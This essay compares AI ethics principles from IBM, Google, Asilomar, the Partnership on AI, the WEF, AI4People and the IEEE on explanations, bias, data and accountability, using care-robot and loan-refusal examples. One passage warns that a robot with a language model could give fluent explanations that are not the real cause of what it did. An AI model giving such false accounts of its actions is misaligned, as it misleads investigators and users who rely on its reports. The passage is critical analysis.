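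Suppose the robot is bringing the woman a glass of water when it stops in a doorway, and she trips over it. With a level 1 recorder, investigators can watch the robot stop and the woman fall. A level 2 log might show that a sensor reported an object ahead and the wheels stopped a second later. At level 3, investigators also learn that the robot decided to abandon the delivery, and they can read the log with standard software. They do not learn until level 4 that it mistook a dark rug for a hole in the floor. At level 5, the maker gives them tools that display all this, perhaps as a timeline, so they do not have to read thousands of lines of data.

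Investigators of driverless car crashes lacked Level 4 transparency. Carmakers often voluntarily shared data from their recorders, but according to the IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the data showed "only what went wrong, not why".

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels do not build on one another, so the maker could offer the simulation instead of the manual. At level 3 the woman could ask the robot why it stopped. At level 4 she could ask beforehand what it would do if she fell, and then decide whether she wanted to be alone with it.

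The other three groups are the general public, safety certifiers, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For the public, which includes the woman's visitors, level 1 requires the robot to make clear that it is a machine. Higher levels require warnings and information about the data it collects, which matters to a visitor who has not agreed to be filmed. Certifiers start with a technical specification and documents on how the maker tested the robot. They may get a simulation at level 3, and higher levels can require source code and everything else needed to repeat the tests, including details of the training data's source.

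If the woman sues, her lawyers can use the investigators' findings. The lawyers also have their own scale, which covers how the company works. In the drafters' example of a hospital cleaning robot, level 1 is a certified quality management system, level 2 an ethical risk assessment, level 3 an ethical governance process and level 4 complete records of all three.

This is far more than any of the other six issuers specified. But a product complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so the care robot would pass with only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a product "compliant" would be misleading, and that its maker should report the level for each group. They leave the choice of levels to a risk assessment. A care home could write the levels into its contract, such as level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. In the hospital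 cleaner example, the company also has to justify not going higher. It leaves out "why" and "what if" answers because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate.

The standard may help the refused loan applicant less. It covers loan recommendation systems, but if the bank's clerk counts as the user, the applicant seems to belong to the general public. The levels for that group cover recognising a machine and knowing what data it collects, but not getting reasons for a decision.

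Explanations can also sound right without being true. Answering "why" and "what if" questions was beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. A robot with a modern language model could answer both fluently, but it might not give the real cause of what it did. The draft rules out such answers by defining transparency as information that is "honest" and relevant to the causes of an action. A tester who checked only that the robot answers would not notice a false explanation. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

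### CertifAIEd and who has used it

The IEEE also set up a certification scheme, CertifAIEd, for organisations that want an outside assessment. Its four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, which match the four questions almost exactly. Assessors can use any combination of these sets, depending on what is relevant to the product, so two products with the same mark may have passed different tests.

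The first real-world trial was with Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that provides transport, energy and cemetery services to more than two million customers. IEEE (2021) announced in November that Vienna was the first city to earn the mark. A later user was Digicust, which automates customs paperwork. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* reports that the assessment took about a year and finished in summer 2024. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, issued the certificate.

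Two named users are few for a scheme that began in 2021, though others may not have publicised their certificates. The IEEE still uses Vienna as its notable example. When it promoted the scheme in Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*, it gave the number of people, 167 in 28 countries, rather than the number of certified products. ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* describes one certificate for individuals, with training, and another for products. Training a professional is quicker and cheaper than assessing a product for a year, so the certificate for individuals may well spread faster, although it gives customers no information about any particular system.

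The scheme is also weaker than what the IEEE recommended in 2019. In a note to the First Edition, it wrote that qualified agencies should certify AI systems "with participation or control of public authorities", as happens with other technical systems before they are used. CertifAIEd is voluntary, and a company issued Digicust's certificate.

The Joint Specification that Silicon Canals reported on would grade products on six principles instead of passing or failing them, as the basis for an "AI Trust label". The six principles closely resemble the EU expert group's seven requirements of 2019, but leave out accountability.

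### Voluntary standards and good results

The 7000 series is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The IEEE normally sells its standards, but in January 2023 it announced that it was making those on AI ethics free to download, with support from industry sponsors and government (IEEE, 2023). Library Learning Space (2023) lists 7000, 7001 and 7002 among them, and the IEEE has since added 7003. Certification still costs money, and the price depends on the project's size and scope.

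Companies have some reasons to follow the standards anyway. *IEEE 7010* notes that following an industry standard can show good faith and reduce liability. That gives the maker of the care robot an incentive to install a good recorder. Following the standard could also help the maker in court against the woman who fell, even if the robot was badly designed.

The more basic limit is that most of these standards cover what an organisation does and records, not how well its system treats people. A lender that approves 30% of rural applicants and 50% of similar urban ones could describe the gap in its bias profile, explain why it accepts it, and leave it unchanged. The IEEE's summary of 7003 includes criteria for choosing test data but no maximum gap between groups. A single maximum would probably have been a mistake, because the right measure of fairness depends so much on the use, but without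 one a certificate on bias mainly shows that someone checked for it.

Records can still lead to better results if someone acts on them. Winfield and colleagues model their levels for investigators on aviation, where they say established methods of accident investigation have contributed to an outstanding safety record. A care robot with a perfect log may still trip people, but investigators would learn from the log that a rug was involved, and the maker could then fix every robot of that model. However, a voluntary standard for robots doesn't provide the public investigators that aviation has, or regulators who can ground an aircraft.

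There is little evidence that companies apply the standards to real products. The worked examples in Winfield and colleagues' paper, the hospital cleaner and a talking teddy bear, are fictional. The drafters said that success would mean use on real systems and more specific versions for fields such as healthcare and driverless cars. Much of the visible interest comes from firms that sell advice or testing. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) offers to help clients build a bias profile. In the IEEE's 2023 announcement, a partner at Ernst and Young praised the certification scheme and mentioned that the firm had helped to develop the standards. These firms presumably expect demand for their services, but that doesn't show that any system has improved.

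### The IEEE's place in European standards

The IEEE advertises CertifAIEd as a way to prepare for the EU's AI Act and says the scheme "aligns with emerging requirements". In the 2023 announcement, an executive at TÜV SÜD went further and said the Act "references many of the components" in the IEEE's free package. The Act was still a draft, and its final text came 18 months later.

The presumption of compliance, which companies are likely to want most, comes with harmonised European standards. The EU's recognised standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the IEEE is not one of those bodies, so alignment does not bring the presumption. A bank that follows 7003 may be well prepared for the Act's rules on data and bias, but it would still have to show that it complies.

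The 7000 standard has had the most uptake in Europe. The two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Austria's national standards body, Austrian Standards, combines it with parts of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, to certify people who can support AI projects. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*, it was the first standards organisation in Europe to offer this. Most of CertifAIEd's known uptake has likewise been in certifying people rather than AI systems.

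The IEEE's work may be useful while the European standards and the Act's high-risk rules are delayed. The rules on credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, and the 7000 series is already available for free. A lender that starts a bias profile and its privacy assessments now will have many of the records it is likely to need by then, though it will have to check them against the European standards once those are complete.

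## The seven sets side by side on explainability, bias, data and accountability

The table grades the texts in order of date. The seven sets make nine texts because IBM and Google each appear twice. For each question, the grade shows whether a text omits it, names a value, describes a practice, or sets a requirement that an outsider can check. AI4People, the World Economic Forum and the IEEE wrote recommendations, so their grades measure what they ask of others.

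| Text | Explanations | Unfair bias | Data handling | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partnership on AI, September 2016 | Value: "understandable and interpretable" | Silent | Value: "protect the privacy" of individuals | Value: "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders" |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | Value: "possible to ascertain why" | Silent | Value: "access, manage and control" | Value: "stakeholders in the moral implications" |
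| World Economic Forum, March 2018 | Requirement: reasons that an authority can review | Requirement: published outside audits | Value: "the right to privacy" | Requirement: a visible route to redress |
| IBM, May 2018 | Value: "must be explainable" | Practice: "continually test our systems" | Requirement: no use of client data "unless they agree" | Silent |
| Google, June 2018 | Practice: "relevant explanations" | Value: "seek to avoid unjust impacts" | Practice: "notice and consent" | Practice: opportunities for "appeal" |
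| AI4People, November 2018 | Practice: "factual, direct, and clear explanation" | Practice: audits for unfair bias | Value: privacy, as part of doing no harm | Requirement: a regulator and compulsory insurance |
| IEEE, March 2019 | Practice: "an unambiguous rationale" | Value: in the commentary only | Practice: software agents that authorise each use | Requirement: a register of who is legally responsible |
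| Google, February 2025 | Silent | Practice: "testing, monitoring" | Value: "promoting privacy and security" | Practice: "human oversight" |
| IBM, 2026 | Value: "designed and developed to provide explanations" | Value: "should operate fairly" | Value: "responsible collection, sharing, and use" | Practice: an internal board |

Some of these grades are close calls. The column on explanations leaves out general openness, such as IBM's 2018 promise to disclose its major sources of training data. Asilomar's requirement for "auditable" explanations comes close to the top grade, but it applies only to court cases. In the data column, IBM's 2018 promise gets the top grade because a client can check it against a signed agreement. The IEEE's later standards on transparency and bias would raise two of its grades if they were counted.

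Leaving aside the two rewrites, all seven sets at least name explanations and data, six name accountability, and five name bias. They overlap much less in describing a practice or something stronger, which four sets do for explanations, four for accountability, three for bias and three for data. None does so for all four.

Six cells have the top grade, and five of them record requirements that the issuer places on others. Only IBM set itself a requirement that an outsider could check, but its 2026 text contains no such requirement.

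Short summaries hide these differences. *Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Columbia University journal, says that under Google's principles AI should be "socially beneficial, fair, safe, and accountable to people", a description that also fits several of the other sets. It reduces IBM's principle on data to a call for transparent policies and leaves out that clients own the data.

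The choice of headings can also hide differences between the sets. Thagard, in *Supplement to Bots and Beasts, ch. 8*, sorted 68 principles from eight proposals, including those of Google, IBM and the IEEE, under the four values of medical ethics. Of these, 42 concern avoiding harm, 36 doing good, 15 justice and 14 autonomy, with some counted more than once. Thagard puts the IEEE's transparency principle under avoiding harm and its accountability principle under both avoiding harm and doing good. The proposals agree well when sorted this way, but the result doesn't show who has to explain what to whom.

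### A refused loan under each set

Suppose a bank received 100 loan applications from the north of a city and 100 from the south, all from people with similar incomes and repayment records. Members of an ethnic minority made 80 of the northern applications and 10 of the southern ones. In both areas, the bank's staff approved 60% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants, so they approved 36 applications in the north (12 majority and 24 minority) and 57 in the south (54 majority and 3 minority).

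The bank then deletes ethnicity from its records and has a supplier train a model on the rest. The model finds a 21-percentage-point gap between the postcodes and nothing else that explains it, so it gives everyone from the north a lower score.

A woman who belongs to the minority applies from the north, and a clerk at the bank refuses her on the model's recommendation. She asks why, whether the model was biased, what data it used and who will answer for the decision. The true answer to her first question is "because of your postcode", which does not reveal that the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. Someone has to compare the two groups' approval rates to discover that.

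If IBM supplied the model under its 2018 principles, most of its promises would be to the bank. IBM promised to say where the main training data came from, but the bank would learn little from this because it supplied the data. IBM also promised to test its systems for bias, and a test of the finished model might find the gap. The woman would get IBM's "firm support" for policies that help people understand such decisions, but that would not help her now. IBM's first principle, that AI should augment human intelligence, leaves the decision with the bank, so the bank would have to answer for it.

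IBM's 2026 text might help her slightly more. It adds that users should know when they are "interacting with an AI system", which a customer could check. But the clerk used this system, so the customer probably doesn't count as a user.

Google's 2018 list fits her case unusually well. The copy that Clarke reproduces includes ethnicity and income among the sensitive characteristics and refers to unjust "impacts" "related to" them. That wording covers a model that never saw her ethnicity, because it concerns the effect and not the inputs. Google also promised to design systems that provide for explanations and appeal, so the software would need some way for her to contest the refusal, though the bank would have to hear the appeal. On data, Google promised an opportunity for notice and consent.

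Under the 2025 version, Google would test the model to avoid unfair bias, and she could perhaps send feedback. The tests may protect her better than the older promise to "seek to avoid" bias, but only if Google thinks to compare postcodes. She would have no way of knowing whether it had done so, and Google would not promise her an explanation or an appeal.

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles are for researchers, so suppose that the model's designer signed them. Because the refusal harmed the applicant, it "should be possible to ascertain why", but the designer could find out and tell nobody. The principles also give people the right to manage and control "the data they generate". For her, that covers her own bank statements but not the earlier applicants' records that led to the refusal.

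The tenets of the Partnership on AI would commit a member supplier to "striving to understand and respect the interests of all parties" that AI may affect, which plainly include a person whose credit is being scored. But the tenets do not give that person anyone to ask, and a general account of how credit scoring works would satisfy the tenet on understandable AI.

She would do best under the World Economic Forum's white paper, if the bank followed it. The bank would tell her that software had helped make the decision and explain the result. An outside auditor who compared approval rates by ethnic group would find the gap, and the bank would have to publish the finding with its response. She could also complain, because OpenGov Asia reports that the paper offers redress to people "affected by disparate impacts", as she was. The consent rule that Sinha found in the paper would help less. The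 bank never used her ethnicity, so it did not need her consent for that, and she could hardly apply for a loan without giving an address.

Under AI4People's recommendations, the loan applicant would rely on public institutions. An ombudsperson could have the model audited, a court would have procedures for examining it, and compulsory insurance could cover the damages. She would also get a clear explanation. Most of these measures depend on a government setting them up, so the paper could not have helped her get the loan in 2018, though she could have used it to lobby her representative.

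Under the IEEE's principles, she would get an "unambiguous rationale" from the bank's system, and a register would list the name of whoever is legally responsible. The register would also describe the training data and the goal the system optimises. If it were open to the public, her lawyer could see that the bank had trained the model to imitate its past approvals rather than to predict repayment. That would be a much better clue to the bias than an explanation of her own refusal.

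Several sets can apply to the same supplier. In the summer of 2018, Google had its own principles, belonged to the Partnership, and employed well-known signatories of the Asilomar list. For this applicant, the Partnership and Asilomar sets would have added little to Google's own promises except Asilomar's right to control her data.

### Who should get the explanation

A loan refusal is serious enough that nearly every set requires an explanation. The sets differ much more on who should receive it.

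AI4People intends explanations for the affected person. Google probably did too in 2018, since it promised explanations together with appeal, but it did not say who would receive them. The World Economic Forum asks for explanations that "end users" can understand, but the end user of a lending model could be the clerk rather than the loan applicant. Erica Kochi, co-chair of the council behind the Forum's paper, was clearer in Quartz. She said companies should provide "appropriate notices" when machine learning makes decisions that significantly affect individuals.

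In 2018, IBM intended explanations mainly for clients, although it also argued that AI must be transparent if the public is to trust it. The Partnership's tenet on understandable AI is about explaining the technology, which suggests that its audience is the general public. Asilomar's principle on courts specifies a "competent human authority", while its principle on harm specifies no recipient. Bill Hibbard called these two principles "much too narrow" in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*.

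The IEEE lists the most recipients of transparency, and the refused applicant falls under the general public unless she sues. The IEEE justifies transparency towards the public as a way "to build confidence in the technology", and an explanation written for that purpose may be quite different from one that helps her contest a refusal.

Under competence, the IEEE's text recommends that creators tell "the parties affected by the output" about the operator's role and the implications of operator error. A person affected by a model's output could then learn that the clerk using the model was free to overrule it. That might be the most useful information for her, because she would then know whom to argue with.

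Both kinds of recipient are needed in this example, because the woman could correct a mistake in her own file but only someone with everyone's results could find the bias. Of the seven, only the Forum's white paper both requires an explanation for people and lets a competent authority review it. AI4People comes close by combining explanations with audits.

### Bias as the main subject, a side issue or an omission

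The Forum's white paper is entirely about bias. It argues, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that discriminatory outcomes both violate human rights and "undermine public trust in machine learning". IBM, Google and AI4People treat bias as one item among several. The Asilomar principles, the Partnership's tenets and the IEEE's eight principles omit it.

Whether the Partnership omits bias depends on which of its texts is compared. Clarke's collection of AI principles contains the Partnership's "thematic pillars", dated April 2018, but not its tenets. Under the pillar "Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI", the Partnership warned of "hidden assumptions and biases in data" and wanted methods to detect and correct them. The pillars describe a research programme, though, and members do not undertake to uphold them.

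The sets that do discuss bias judge it by different standards. IBM said in 2018 that it tests its systems to align their output with "human values and expectations". In the loan example, the result depends heavily on whose expectations those are. If IBM had asked the bank's loan officers, the model would have passed, because it reproduces their decisions. The Forum wanted companies to seek the views of the people a system affects, and people from the north of the city would be far more likely than the loan officers to object.

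Google wrote in 2018 that algorithms and datasets can "reflect, reinforce, or reduce unfair biases". The postcode model reflects the old bias and may reinforce it. It marks down majority applicants in the north too, and if the bank retrains it on its own decisions, the gap between the postcodes will seem even better supported by evidence.

The Forum's work often discusses data, such as postcodes, that can stand in for sensitive characteristics. The white paper describes a hiring system that favours people with influential social networks, and so filters out people from poorer backgrounds and people who are cautious about posting online. Kochi imagined health insurers using shopping history to pick out expensive customers. Deleting a sensitive characteristic from the data would not solve either problem. Neither IBM's list nor Google's discusses such stand-ins, although Google's 2018 wording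 happens to cover them.

### Whose data it is

The Asilomar list and the IEEE give individuals control over their data, while IBM in 2018 gave ownership to the business client. The Partnership and Google promise to protect privacy without saying whose data it is, although in 2018 Google also offered "control over the use of data". AI4People and the Forum say little about this.

IBM and the IEEE contradict each other on who is entitled to the insights drawn from data. IBM wrote that "the insights produced on IBM's cloud or from IBM's AI" belong to its clients. The IEEE holds that individuals are entitled to see and share their data, and to benefit from "the insights it provides". The woman's credit score is an insight that the model drew partly from her data. Under IBM's principle the score belongs to the bank, and IBM does not mention any claim that she might have. She could at least see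 the score under the IEEE's principle, and perhaps take it to another lender. This is the clearest case in the seven sets where one organisation could not easily follow two of them at once, and a summary that put both principles under "privacy" would miss it.

In a 2016 position paper in Clarke's collection, a digital working group of the Greens in the European Parliament rejected "data ownership" altogether, arguing that it runs counter to data protection as a fundamental right and treats data as "a tradable commodity". The argument has some force in the loan example. If the woman owned her data, the bank could make her sell it as a condition of the loan, whereas she would keep a right that she could not sell. But IBM was mostly talking about companies' data, such as sales records, and ownership is a natural way to think about that.

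IBM's data principle also covers what a government may do with data that a company stores, a subject the other sets barely mention. IBM argued that "clients, not governments, should determine where their data is stored" and supported trade agreements that limit rules on keeping data within a country. This would matter to a bank with branches in several countries, but not to the applicant, unless her own government wanted the data kept at home so that its courts could reach it.

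Even the strongest individual right would have done little about the bias, because the model learned from the earlier applicants' records, and no single record is unfair in a way its owner could notice. Audits deal with such bias better than ownership or consent.

### Answering to managers, members, auditors or applicants

The word "accountability" covers at least four arrangements in these texts.

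IBM's 2026 text and Google's 2025 principles rely on internal review. IBM presents its Responsible Technology Board alongside its principles, so the 2026 text scores higher on accountability than the 2018 one, which was written before the board existed. The board's co-chairs compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". The comparison suits internal review because brakes serve the driver, but IBM's page includes no equivalent of the traffic law that pedestrians also depend on.

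The Partnership on AI treats accountability as dialogue with "a broad range of stakeholders". The World Economic Forum and AI4People want outside audits, which AI4People would combine with a regulator. Both also offered some form of redress, as did Google in 2018.

Redress and audits catch different faults. Suppose 64 people from the north are refused loans and all of them appeal. A reviewer who looks at each file separately sees a low score and may well uphold all 64 refusals. An auditor sees the pattern but does not overturn the refusals. Google's 2018 list left a gap because it promised appeals but no outside audit. The Forum and AI4People include both.

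Unlike all of these, the IEEE's register identifies who is responsible without requiring them to do anything. Kochi made a related proposal that companies' codes of conduct should set out how each person involved in a discriminatory model "would be considered and held responsible". This goes further than IBM's or Google's principles, neither of which mentions consequences for staff.

The sets also leave open whether accountability depends on explanation. The IEEE wrote that accountability is "not possible without transparency", and AI4People combined the two in a single principle. In a January 2017 text that Clarke reproduces, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, instead held institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when nobody could explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.

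The Association's position seems better for the applicant. If a bank is accountable only when its decision can be explained, it can use an obscure model as an excuse, while a bank that chose a simple model is easier to blame. If the bank has to answer either way, it has a reason to choose a model it can explain. But the IEEE is right that when a bank and its supplier share responsibility, a court can't divide the damages between them until somebody knows what went wrong.

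### Weapons, surveillance, jobs and superintelligence

The four questions leave out some subjects that matter greatly to a few of the issuers.

Google's 2018 exclusion was the only commitment on weapons that a company made about its own products. Asilomar's principle concerns an arms race, which no single signatory can prevent. The Partnership's members oppose AI that would violate international conventions, which would rule out some weapons but not all. The IEEE left its chapter on weapons out of the First Edition. IBM does not mention weapons in either text, and Google's current list no longer does since its rewrite.

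In 2018, Google said it would not build certain surveillance technologies, while IBM said it had not handed over client data under any bulk surveillance programme. IBM could sell surveillance equipment without contradicting its statement, and Google could have handed over data without contradicting its own, so marking "surveillance" for both in a comparison would wrongly suggest that they shared a position.

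IBM wrote more about jobs in 2018 than most of the others. It wanted schools to teach skills that employers need, and governments to support companies that retrain their staff. IBM asked governments and individuals to adapt, while UNI Global Union, a trade union federation, wanted duties for employers. In 2017 the union had asked for "corporate accountability" for displaced workers, according to the text in Clarke's collection. The Asilomar list is closer to the union's goal because it says everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates, but it doesn't say who would have to pay. IBM dropped its positions on education and automation taxes from the 2026 text, which says only that technology should free people for "more value-adding" tasks.

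Only the Asilomar list has principles on superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the 27 proposals they compared covered neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, and they recommended long-term planning for both. The IEEE omitted its chapter on the subject but wrote that AI systems should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". In January 2017, IBM predicted that its systems would not realistically become conscious or act independently. It may have left superintelligence out of its 2018 principles because of this forecast rather than a lack of interest in safety.

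### Does the author or the date explain the pattern?

A rough test scores each cell of the table from zero points for silence to three for a checkable requirement. Out of 12 points, the Partnership and Asilomar get 3 each, IBM's 2018 list 6, Google's 7, AI4People and the IEEE 8 each, and the Forum 10. The two rewrites get 5 each. The totals are crude, because a requirement is not worth exactly three values, and nine texts are very few.

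At first sight, a text's date seems to matter more than its type of author. Both texts from before 2018 score 3, and the five later ones score between 6 and 10. Author type, as usually labelled, explains little, because the non-profit and professional bodies include both the lowest scores and the highest.

Whether a set covers bias also seems to depend on when it was written. The Partnership, Asilomar and IBM all left bias out of the lists they wrote up to January 2017, while every set from 2018 or 2019 at least discusses it. IBM is the best evidence because it published in both periods. Its first list didn't mention bias, and sixteen months later the company promised continual testing.

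But the Association for Computing Machinery also published its principles in January 2017, the month of the Asilomar conference, and the first is that owners, designers and users should be aware of possible biases. The Association wanted institutions to test routinely for discriminatory harm and encouraged them to publish the results. So anyone writing principles at the time could have addressed bias. The Association was writing specifically about algorithms that make decisions about people, whereas the Asilomar participants were covering the whole future of AI. This difference in scope probably explains their different choices better than timing does.

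For accountability, who wrote the principles matters more than when. The Forum, IBM, Google and AI4People all published within nine months of each other in 2018, so the date can hardly explain how they differ. The Forum's council and AI4People's committee, which would not have to carry out their own recommendations, asked for outside audits. IBM and Google would have had to accept such audits, and neither offered to. The IEEE also fits the pattern, since it asked other organisations to register their systems. It is therefore more useful to distinguish groups that bind themselves from groups that advise others than to distinguish industry from non-profits. The Partnership was formally a non-profit, but its founding companies wrote the tenets for themselves, and the tenets are cautious, as expected.

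The rewrites also suggest that the principles don't simply improve over time. Google's lost two points between 2018 and 2025, and IBM's lost one between 2018 and 2026. If later texts were stronger merely because people had learned more about AI, these rewrites should have been the strongest.

Zeng and colleagues compared types of author in their larger collection by counting how often each group used certain words. Companies referred to collaboration more than other authors did, and to privacy and security less. The researchers suggest that privacy and security are sensitive subjects for companies. IBM's 2018 list partly fits this pattern, because it says a great deal about clients' data and much less about the privacy of the people in it. The heading of its long passage on data, "Data and insights belong to their creator", contains none of the keywords the study used for privacy. Governments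 referred to accountability significantly less than academic bodies did, but the result for governments is based on only four documents, two of them from the same Japanese ministry.

Ranking the sets by how many subjects they cover can also nearly reverse the ranking by strength. Clarke scored each document in the collection by how many of 50 principles for responsible AI it reflected at least modestly. Asilomar scored 11, Google's 2018 list and IBM's list of September 2018 each scored 7, the Partnership's pillars scored 5, and the principles in the IEEE's 2017 draft scored only 3. Asilomar scored highest because its 23 short items touch on so many subjects. The IEEE draft covers few, but one of its recommendations led to the IEEE's transparency standard.

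## Whether the agreement is real and whether it changes conduct

Most researchers who compare AI principles count the subjects each document covers, as Clarke did. The agreement looks strong by this measure, but two issuers can use the same word for different commitments, or one can take the word from the other. A company can also publish a principle without changing its conduct.

### The main counts

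Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of their 84 documents into 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines were converging on these five principles but differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. The sample leans heavily towards rich countries. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country produced any.

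*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) groups 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. Every document touched on fairness and non-discrimination, and nearly all touched on privacy and accountability. The paper calls the themes a "normative core" but also describes the global conversation about AI as "fractured". In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines (22 in the version published a year later) and found privacy, accountability and fairness in 17 each. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) covers the most documents, identifying 17 principles across 200 of them, with transparency the most common.

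In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff and colleagues compared 112 documents by the type of organisation that wrote them. The documents came from 25 countries and were published between 2016 and mid-2019, and the study recorded how many of 25 topics each one covered and in what depth. Governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than companies did, engaged more with law and regulation, and involved more people in the writing. Jobin and colleagues found a similar split on transparency, where data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The consensus therefore seems weakest on who should check a company's work. IBM's and Google's lists also differ from those of the World Economic Forum and AI4People on this point.

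### What a count of shared words can show

A count shows which subjects issuers think they have to mention. IBM's January 2017 list did not mention fairness, an omission that would have looked odd by 2019. That is a real change, even if some issuers added the word only because others had.

Of the 21 guidelines that Hagendorff compared, only one discussed the hidden resources and labour that AI requires, such as energy and the human work of labelling data. Only two discussed protecting whistleblowers, one of them the IEEE's First Edition.

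Two issuers can be counted as supporting the same principle without having made the same commitment. Jobin and colleagues grouped bias, diversity, access, redress and the ability to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness". A supplier of lending software that only tests for bias and one that only hears complaints would both count as supporting justice and fairness, although tests and complaints catch different faults.

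The totals also depend on how the researcher reads each text. Hagendorff marks the Asilomar principles as covering fairness, non-discrimination and justice, presumably because they call for shared benefits, although they never mention bias. He gives Google's 2018 list no mark for accountability, although being accountable to people was one of its seven objectives. He may have counted that objective under human oversight, which he does mark for Google. This is defensible, since Google's text on that objective was partly about human control, but another reader could easily have denied Asilomar the fairness mark and given Google the accountability mark.

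Hagendorff also wrote that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats. This is wrong, because the Asilomar list was one of the 21 guidelines and its principle 21 mentions "existential risks". Such mistakes are easy to make when one person reduces hundreds of pages to a grid, so small differences between counts probably mean little.

Hagendorff explains the agreement by suggesting that the most popular subjects tend to be those for which engineers have technical fixes, or could develop them. Engineers can use fairness metrics to measure bias and explanation tools to interpret opaque models, but they can't fix the working conditions of data labellers with software. If this is right, the agreement partly reflects what engineers know how to do, and not only what people think is important. The explanation works less well for accountability, which Hagendorff also lists among the subjects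 that suit technical solutions, because software can record who approved a loan model but can't make a bank answer to anyone for it.

### How independent the seven sets are

The seven sources did not reach their views separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had. Some of the links between them are much stronger than others.

The closest link among these sets of principles is that AI4People built its list partly from the Asilomar principles, the IEEE's second draft and the Partnership on AI's tenets.

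Some of the organisations are also linked. IBM and Google helped found the Partnership and write its tenets before either had published its own list. IBM is also a partner of the World Economic Forum, although the Forum's 2018 white paper came from a council on human rights, not from the Forum's corporate members.

Some of these initiatives also have people in common. IBM's Francesca Rossi has ties to four of the seven, and Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice-chair of the IEEE's initiative and led the World Economic Forum's work on AI. Personal links are weaker evidence of borrowing than textual ones, because organisations that share a member can still hold different views. In 2018, for example, IBM promised to test its own systems, and six months later AI4People's committee, which included Rossi, recommended a regulator and compulsory insurance.

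The World Economic Forum's white paper is probably the most independent of the seven, because it started from the UN's principles on business and human rights. It is also the strongest on bias and redress. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the other issuers agreed partly because they shared a starting point.

The large counts have the same problem. The 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues examined include nine by the seven issuers, since IBM and the IEEE each appear twice. They also include AI4People's paper, all six of its sources, and the European guidelines that drew on it. An idea that began at Asilomar could therefore count three times. This overlap has little effect on the totals, though it matters much more when there are only seven texts. Leaving out AI4People and the European guidelines, both of which cover transparency, would reduce transparency's share from 73 of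 84 documents to 71 of 82, which is still 87%.

IBM and Google sat on the same board and accepted the same tenets, so they almost certainly knew each other's ideas. This makes their disagreements more significant. In 2018, for example, Google promised people a way to appeal and IBM did not.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The Oxford data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known argument against relying on this consensus in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argues that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are so broad that people with opposed political views can endorse them, which only postpones their disagreement until someone has to apply the words. For example, a bank that approves loans for equal proportions of two groups and a bank that applies one credit threshold to everybody can both say they are fair, and each may think the other is discriminating.

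The four principles of medical ethics are just as broad, and doctors have used them for decades. Mittelstadt replies that medicine has four things AI development lacks.

Medical practitioners share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put it first. A developer of lending software works for a supplier, which works for a bank, and the loan applicant is not a client of any of them. Doctors have also developed detailed norms of good practice over medicine's long history as a profession, while developers come from many backgrounds and have no equivalent tradition.

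The other two differences are in how principles are applied and enforced. Hospitals have ethics committees, review procedures and a large body of past cases that help staff turn "respect autonomy" into a decision about a particular patient. A doctor who breaks the rules can be sued or lose the right to practise, while a developer who ignores a company's AI principles may have broken no law and can usually get another job.

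The comparison makes medicine look slightly better than it is. Doctors also work for institutions that want to save money, and their professional bodies have sometimes protected bad doctors. But Mittelstadt's argument depends only on a difference of degree between medicine and AI development, and that difference is large.

Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2019. IEEE 7000 gives engineers a method for turning values into design requirements, and the EU's AI Act will apply legal requirements to high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, from December 2027. Developers still lack a duty to the people their systems affect, and that gap looks much harder to close. The Act will give a bank some obligations to a loan applicant, but it will not require the bank's developers to put the applicant's interests before the bank's.

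Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI, as states license doctors, and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations than of individual developers. The second proposal seems more practical because a single developer rarely decides whether a product goes on sale, and the company can replace a developer who refuses to build it.

### Ethics washing and the replies to it

*Ethics washing* is the charge that an organisation publishes ethical commitments to look responsible, or to avoid regulation, without changing what it does. Hagendorff argues that ethics appeals to companies because nobody can enforce it. Their guidelines suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough, and they calm public critics while the criticised practices continue. Hagendorff names the Partnership on AI as an example, because companies can point to their membership whenever someone proposes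 serious regulation.

Hagendorff doesn't show a company using its membership in this way, and motives are hard to prove. Google wrote its principles under pressure from its employees, not from a legislature. If European companies and their American competitors hoped that principles would prevent regulation, they failed in the EU, which passed the AI Act anyway. The charge fits the United States better, because in 2023 its government asked companies for voluntary commitments that were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

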